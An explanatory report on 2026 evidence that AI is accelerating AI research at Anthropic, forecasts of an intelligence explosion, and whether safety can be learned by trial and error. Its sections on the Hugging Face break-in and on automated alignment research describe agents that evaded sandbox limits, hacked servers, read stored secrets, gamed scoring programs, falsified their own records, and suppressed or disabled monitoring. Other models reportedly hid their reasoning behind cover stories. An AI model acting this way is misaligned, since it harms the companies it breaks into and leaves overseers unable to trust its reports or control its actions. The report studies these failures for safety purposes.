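*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in the spring of 2026. The post suggests that Mythos was simply a larger and more expensive kind of model, in which case progress might slow again with later models. It also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make their scores higher on Anthropic's own index than in Epoch's independent tests. Ramez Naam tried to account for such differences by converting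 the Mythos score to Epoch's public scale.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public data aren't enough to determine how fast AI is progressing, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and release some of them late or never. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR look at its internal records. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has changed more forecasts than any other evidence from this year.

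METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the data the team reviewed, which included benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

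Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

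When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent gain is only a correction. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable measures of ability. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which would also make the later rise look steeper. If so, part of the doubling was Anthropic catching up, and the field as a whole has sped up less.

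The best public argument for a lasting change in the pace of progress, rather than a one-time jump, depends on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models don't fit that explanation because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

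#### How much of it was AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One told METR that staff now test many ideas they would once have dropped because programming a single one could take up to two days. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though staff reported "signs of life". The research METR describes was therefore done mostly by people, using much better tools.

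In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it just as important that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model.

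Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That is plausible, since METR based its conclusion on more than the benchmark scores. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR also depends on companies for access, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period.

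The conclusion is more credible because it went against what METR's own people had expected, and a bias toward their earlier views would have led them to report a smaller number. According to Mowshowitz, they had not foreseen much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed at which researchers work. The argument uses effective compute, a common measure of capability equal to training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the entire speedup.

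If algorithms used to account for half of the growth in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double while growth from other sources stays the same. If they used to account for two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it, and uses a range of 2 to 3.

Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so progress rises with the square root of labor when compute stays the same. On this assumption, researchers would need to do 4 to 9 times as much work to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

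This would be enough at the start, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, but they still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI would need to speed researchers up about tenfold, so that each does ten days of work in one day. Cotra stresses that the necessary speedup could be substantially more or less.

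Anthropic's own staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People judge their own speed badly, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

A controlled trial gives a more reliable but much narrower result. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Reaching tenfold would take about four successive gains of that size. The trial was a pilot with one task, and the task suits AI well because a script's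 running time is easy to measure.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If labor were a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could speed up progress by a factor of only about 2.2. Anthropic could then have reached 2.5 or 3 only by also using more compute for its experiments.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic used more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use a lot of compute to test ideas that never go into a finished model. Tadepalli concludes that if this compute grew along with researchers' productivity, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

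The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula for combining labor and compute. If both increase by the same factor, the formula attributes 55% of the gain to labor and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%. It attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute, leaving the remaining 20% unexplained. Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher said the staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

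Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a rational company would do, and has no record of Anthropic adding it. The inference also assumes that each additional chip costs about as much as the last. If chips get much more expensive as a company buys more, it will buy fewer and AI will deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute.

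According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure was $433 million for all of 2023 but almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. But steady fourfold annual growth doesn't explain why progress sped up in late 2025. To explain that, the compute used for experiments would have to have grown faster than before, perhaps because Anthropic diverted it from customers or final training runs.

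The reply also weakens Cotra's inference. In Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles if labor and experiment compute both rise to twice their old trend, so researchers might need to be only two or three times as productive, at least at first.

If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, then AI also indirectly caused the 36%. But only the labor contribution is relevant to an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. Without the other contributions, METR's doubling falls to a speedup of about 1.4 times.

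### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing, among other figures, how much research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic based this estimate on its own models' ratings of who was leading, which might be wrong. Even if the level is wrong, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to dismiss, as long as the rating method stayed the same. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the first quarter probably contains the tasks that were easiest to hand over, so the rest may not follow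 as quickly.

### How forecasters read the evidence

The AI Futures Project, whose members had published the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or roughly 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). A speedup of that size puts the world about five months ahead of their scenario.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI that beats the top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance before 2029. Their methods lead to somewhat different dates:

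| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

These results support one another less than they seem to, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the full model put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues say they have not worked out why it was wrong. Keeping only the few runs that happened to match does not fix a model, and those runs may match for the wrong reasons. The forecast is also sensitive to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic's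 progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's 80% share amounts to a speedup of about 1.2, which is what Greenblatt had expected.

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now thinks that a very fast one is quite possible. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, mainly because companies are automating AI research. By the test he proposed in 2018, a takeoff is fast if world output doubles within one year without first doubling over four years. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

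Later that month, Kokotajlo discussed the same evidence with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of a software explosion on roughly fixed compute and data at 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

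Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive than they look because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

### What is left of the doubts

The new evidence is partly consistent with Lambert's account of friction. METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, where he expected AI to help most. But he also expected waste to grow as companies added agents and chips. METR saw no sign that this waste would stop the acceleration within a year. If the undisclosed analysis supports that judgment, it is evidence against his account.

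Narayanan had said that certain evidence would change his mind, including AI companies letting their systems lead teams. Anthropic's 26% figure comes close to that. It does not meet his other condition, that skills learned in controlled settings carry over to messy real tasks, because AI research is done on computers, where a failed experiment usually harms nobody. Patel also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Slow adoption, which Narayanan's view would predict, is one possible answer.

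Naam's doubt about large groups of similar agents also applies less to this kind of work, because ten such agents can try ten changes to a training program and test which one worked. Anthropic's researchers describe much of their speedup this way, so that speedup could continue for some time even if AI's judgment improved slowly.

### Has an explosion begun?

Public evidence makes it very unlikely that the pace of progress has stayed the same since 2023, and gives some support to the claim that AI is now an important cause. It isn't yet enough to distinguish fast, steady growth from the early part of an explosion, and the growth equation shows why.

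In that equation, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*). Efficiency used to triple every year, so at twice the old pace it would double about three times a year. Three doublings would raise the growth rate by 23% if *λ* − *β* is 0.1, which eventually leads to explosive growth, or lower it by 19% if *λ* − *β* is −0.1, which leads to a gradual slowdown. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a measurement with similar precision could not detect either change.

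A strong explosion would be much easier to see. With a difference of 0.5, the growth rate would be 2.8 times as high after three doublings. But the equation describes fully automated research, which Anthropic does not yet have.

The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the same assessment after a year, with a record of how much compute went to experiments. If Anthropic were still progressing at about twice its old pace in October 2027, the recent change would look like a move to a higher steady rate. A pace of five or six times the old one would be hard to explain without a feedback loop, especially if experiment compute had grown no faster than usual. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic or a rival may already have a superhuman AI researcher by then.

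## Can safety be worked out by trial and error as AI improves?

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail, finding out why and fixing it. The main hope attached to gradual growth is that people can do the same with AI. That hope rests on five premises:

1. Dangerous failures appear first in milder forms.
2. Someone notices them.
3. Researchers work out what caused them.
4. The fix still works on stronger systems.
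5. Developers or governments have the fix in place before those systems arrive.

The plan needs all five to hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold 59% of the time. At 80% each, they would all hold only about a third of the time. These figures are only illustrations, and if one of the five doesn't hold, that need not ruin the plan, because a failure that people miss in one model may turn up again in the next. Slow growth makes mild early failures more likely and leaves more time to act on them, but people still have to notice a failure, explain it correctly and find a lasting fix.

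### How AI companies rely on this hope

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap. In that case, the only way to practice for it would be to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks releasing models helps safety. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases each system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one while society adapts. OpenAI adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may limit some models to trusted users.

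Critics objected mainly to where this puts the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the statement makes the company favor releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that the plan for superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

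Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), states a similar assumption more precisely. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capabilities will improve without large jumps relative to the computing power, research effort and data that go into them. If so, developers can test their safety methods as they go, and the methods don't have to work on arbitrarily powerful AI. The plan still calls for foresight, and for wider safety margins where improvements are harder to predict.

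DeepMind's continuity assumption deliberately leaves out calendar time. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a gain in ability that used to take a year takes about five weeks. Developers still get as many intermediate systems to learn from, but only a tenth of the time to study each one. The assumption can therefore hold during an intelligence explosion that leaves almost no time for trial and error.

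### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and that was running with fewer safeguards than its public products.

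OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The check that worried them most did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

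The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its customers' data was unaffected.

Other companies had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions reports from Anthropic and Meta of models escaping their test environments. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

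### Did milder failures come first?

Early signs did appear in this case. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes and found ways onto the internet despite the restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another early sign. OpenAI had told a model built for long tasks to post some results only in the company's internal chat, but the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same obstacle.

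Yudkowsky's main objection concerns a later stage. He argued in 2022 that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Nobody could learn from a failure at that point. Earlier systems can provide practice, but by definition they could not have killed everyone, so safety methods developed on them have to work in a situation where nobody has tested them.

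Christiano replied the same year. He agreed that people can't afford to fail on the critical attempt, but thought they could learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures. He had argued in 2018 that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor. If so, much of what worked on the predecessor should still work on its successor. His reply is convincing for failures that grow with ability, such as the cheating at OpenAI, but less convincing for failures that depend on opportunity, such as those of the AI Yudkowsky imagined, which does nothing suspicious until it can hide everything.

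### Did anyone notice?

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem but did not recognize what they had seen. One team observed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team's repair happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders in charge of the repair did not know about the board. Within days the agents had built a new one.

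Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on July 20, after an alert about its own network. By then the attack had largely died down. OpenAI has since concluded that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

Failures are harder to notice when a model can tell it is in a test. If a model behaves well only in tests, it will pass them all, and its developers will learn nothing about what it will do elsewhere. The agents in July posed a different problem, because they knew they were in a test and behaved badly in order to pass it. But they also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, which people rely on to notice failures. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

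Gradualists can answer that models will be bad at deception before they are good at it, so developers will catch the early attempts. The July agents fit this well, since they often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorized. Anyone reading that at the time would have been alarmed. But developers may not keep getting such clear warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from unnamed sources that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

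### Did researchers find the cause?

In its investigation, OpenAI identified four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI traced some of this to training, where agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for workarounds when the intended tools were missing or broken, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score.

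The explanation is plausible, and it gives developers something specific to change. But the part about training comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigation covered only the weeks around the attack. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder (2026).

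### Will the fixes work on stronger systems?

OpenAI tested its remedies on the same kind of task. When the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products, its tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which a second AI reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but they concern a failure OpenAI had already studied, and it had improved its monitors with hindsight.

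Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best-known reason to expect such fixes to fail later. In the "sharp left turn" he described in 2022, an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new kinds of problems, but the effects of the training that made it well behaved do not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and their intelligence works far outside the conditions in which it evolved. The goal of leaving descendants carried over less well, since people invented contraception. If AI follows the same course, safety methods that worked on every earlier system could stop working just when AI becomes most dangerous.

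Gradualists reply that evolution involved no foresight or deliberate correction, whereas developers can examine and retrain a model at every stage. AI's abilities have also spread unevenly, so a loss of good behavior might appear in one domain at a time. The July incident partly supports both sides. OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication resulted from training agents to work in teams. The skill of cooperating carried over to a setting where OpenAI had not allowed it, but for hundreds of agents the limits on that skill did not carry over, which is a small version of what Soares described. However, some agents refused to take part, and the problem became visible while people could still correct it.

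Later events give some reason to doubt that monitoring will keep working. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit that cites two OpenAI findings. The company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research in November found that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If that is right, each new generation of models requires new evidence that the old methods still work.

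### Will the fixes arrive in time?

A safety measure has to work on the systems that exist when it takes effect, which may be far stronger than the ones that prompted it. The table shows how much AI's time horizon grows while people prepare a response, using METR's old estimate of the doubling time and a figure close to its recent one.

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
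|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |

If horizons double every four months, they will double six times during the two years a rule might take to pass. If models could do 12-hour tasks when lawmakers started, they could do 768-hour tasks by the end, which is more than four months of full-time work. A horizon 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous, but it may make some rules outdated. A duty to report incidents may still make sense after six doublings, but a list of specific tests probably won't.

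OpenAI responded within weeks. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. It now monitors the reasoning of all its models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After a severe alert, staff have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1, six weeks after admitting its role in the break-in, OpenAI said it would soon release its next model, Astra, broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

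Courts move more slowly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued on November 16, by which time OpenAI had already released both Astra and a successor. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

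Congress has passed none of its many proposals. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models. It was written somewhat less quickly than those dates suggest, since the posted draft was dated July 13, before the public knew of the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). By late September, bipartisan negotiations in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

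In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The SI Force, a White House body, acted sooner, giving leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is still more than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, long enough for horizons to grow about 2.5 times at the faster rate. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on leading AI models that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

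#### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that when a leading company first demonstrates a dangerous capability, few others can match it, but computing gets cheaper and methods spread until nearly anyone can. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and argues that using it to strengthen society's defenses is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the capability from spreading. After a demonstration of AI hacking, for example, banks and hospitals could use the buffer to repair their software.

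Relying on an adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability spreads widely, requires neither perfect foresight nor a permanent ban. It works best against misuse by people who have to wait for the technology to reach them. It offers little protection from the developer's own model, which has the capability from the first day, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A buffer is now running for everyone else, since OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be able to do what its agents did.

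### When the strongest models stay inside the company

Society at large can learn by trial and error only if it can see what it is dealing with. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

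These accounts are anonymous and don't measure the size of the gap, but the companies have confirmed that it exists. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic considered it a smaller advance than Mythos. By November, however, an unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

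Faster progress widens the gap between unreleased and public models even if companies hold models back for no longer than before. Suppose the public always sees models six months late. When horizons doubled every seven months, the unreleased model's horizon was 1.8 times as long as the public one's. At one doubling every four months, it is 2.8 times as long. Lawmakers who judge AI by the products they can try would then be preparing for systems that are already out of date.

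Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, and it can lengthen an adaptation buffer if the company announces what the model can do. OpenAI did roughly this in August when, before releasing Astra, it disclosed that the model might have reached the company's critical level of hacking ability. If a company keeps the capability secret, the buffer gets shorter for everyone else. If rivals catch up after twelve months and the first company says nothing for the first five, society has only seven months to prepare.

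A model can also cause harm while it is kept internal, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A company can still learn from its own use of a model. In a small, monitored internal trial, OpenAI found several failures, paused access and built new safeguards, and it presented this as a success for iterative deployment. But outsiders learn from internal use only if the company tells them about it, and a few thousand employees will run into fewer kinds of trouble than millions of customers.

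A company could compromise by keeping its strongest models internal and selling only what they produce, such as scientific results or specialized tools. OpenAI's statement on safety had already allowed for this. The public would then see AI's successes without learning how it behaves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that Anthropic had a model that was very capable at mathematics, but not whether that model follows instructions when nobody is watching.

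Outside investigators can supply some of the missing information, though so far companies have set the terms of their work. OpenAI invited METR to investigate after the July attack, set the dates and topics METR could cover, and could redact anything not already public.

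## Can today's uneven AI help make later AI safe?

METR's investigators relied on AI agents to read much of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and many safety researchers want to use AI for safety work on a far larger scale. AI that is strong but can still be controlled could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It could also search other AI systems for faults and help defend society against attacks. If AI speeds up only the research that makes it more capable, people working on safety will fall further behind.

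### From Superalignment to "AI for AI safety"

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power and a four-year deadline. The plan, which Leike explains in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. People would use each model to help align the next, so they would never have to align a superintelligence directly. The team no longer exists, but Leike has continued this line of research at Anthropic.

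In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* extended the plan beyond alignment research. AI could also find and fix weak points in software, forecast risks, or help rival countries verify an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI makes AI more capable. In the other, AI improves safety, which lets people safely use stronger AI to improve safety further. The second loop has to outpace the first or hold it back.

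In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith's case for automation starts with an AI that can safely do all alignment research as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. So if people could build a safe superintelligence without AI help, they could build the AI researcher first and then get much faster help. That seems right, but people also have to be able to tell when they have built a safe AI researcher.

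Some critics think the plan's steps are in the wrong order. Connor Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, say that people must solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI's help with it. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders wanted people to stop attempting alignment at their current level of intelligence and work on enhancing human intelligence first. Carlsmith answers that an AI too weak to overpower humanity can do useful work even if nobody fully trusts its goals.

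### A window that speed can close

Using today's AI to make later AI safe requires a period in which AI can improve safety a great deal but still can't take control, given the precautions around it. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot", but he isn't sure that it exists or that it would last long enough to matter.

Suppose AI becomes very useful for safety research at some time horizon and becomes able to overpower people when its horizon is 16 times as long, which is four doublings later. At METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, the window between those two points lasts 28 months. At one doubling every four months it lasts 16 months, and at one a month, which might happen in an intelligence explosion, it lasts four months. The factor of 16 is invented, and a time horizon is a poor measure of danger, but any fixed number of doublings takes less time when each doubling is faster.

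A short window would matter less if safety work sped up by the same factor, but some of it can't. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for days takes days to observe, and researchers may need many such runs to measure it. For this reason, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. People and governments don't speed up much either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the last century's events squeezed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

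Gradual growth also keeps the steps between models small. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a chain in which each generation of AI helps people show that the next one is safe. The hope is that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to align it.

Jaggedness complicates the idea of a single window, which assumes a single scale of ability. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay called this an oversimplification, and Carlsmith notes that different kinds of safety work may have different windows. The events of 2026 suggest that they do, since AI agents could break into another company's servers while the best models were still poor judges of research proposals. The period in which AI's hacking ability is safe may be ending before its research judgment becomes very useful.

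One of Carlsmith's practical worries is "uneven capability arrival", meaning that AI may learn to automate capabilities research well before it can do the work that safety needs. AI improves fastest where a program can check the result, and capabilities researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Alignment researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments "fuzzy" because they have no clear standard of success and experts may disagree.

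### What AI can already do in safety research

#### Running experiments

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a small-scale version of a central alignment problem, which is how people could supervise AI smarter than they are. In the experiment, a weak model acts as the teacher. It labels training examples for a stronger student, and some of the labels are wrong. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

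score = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels. A score of 0.23 means the student gets 64.6% right, and 0.97 means 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

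One of the agents' best ideas made no clear difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For instance, they worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

In a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults and try them on small models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers,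 who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents could try about 150 methods per fault, so luck also contributed to their best scores.

The later version of the study replaced "reliably" in its title with "well-characterized", which describes the result better. Each fault already had several benchmarks, so the agents had scores to improve, which they would not have for a fault that nobody has discovered.

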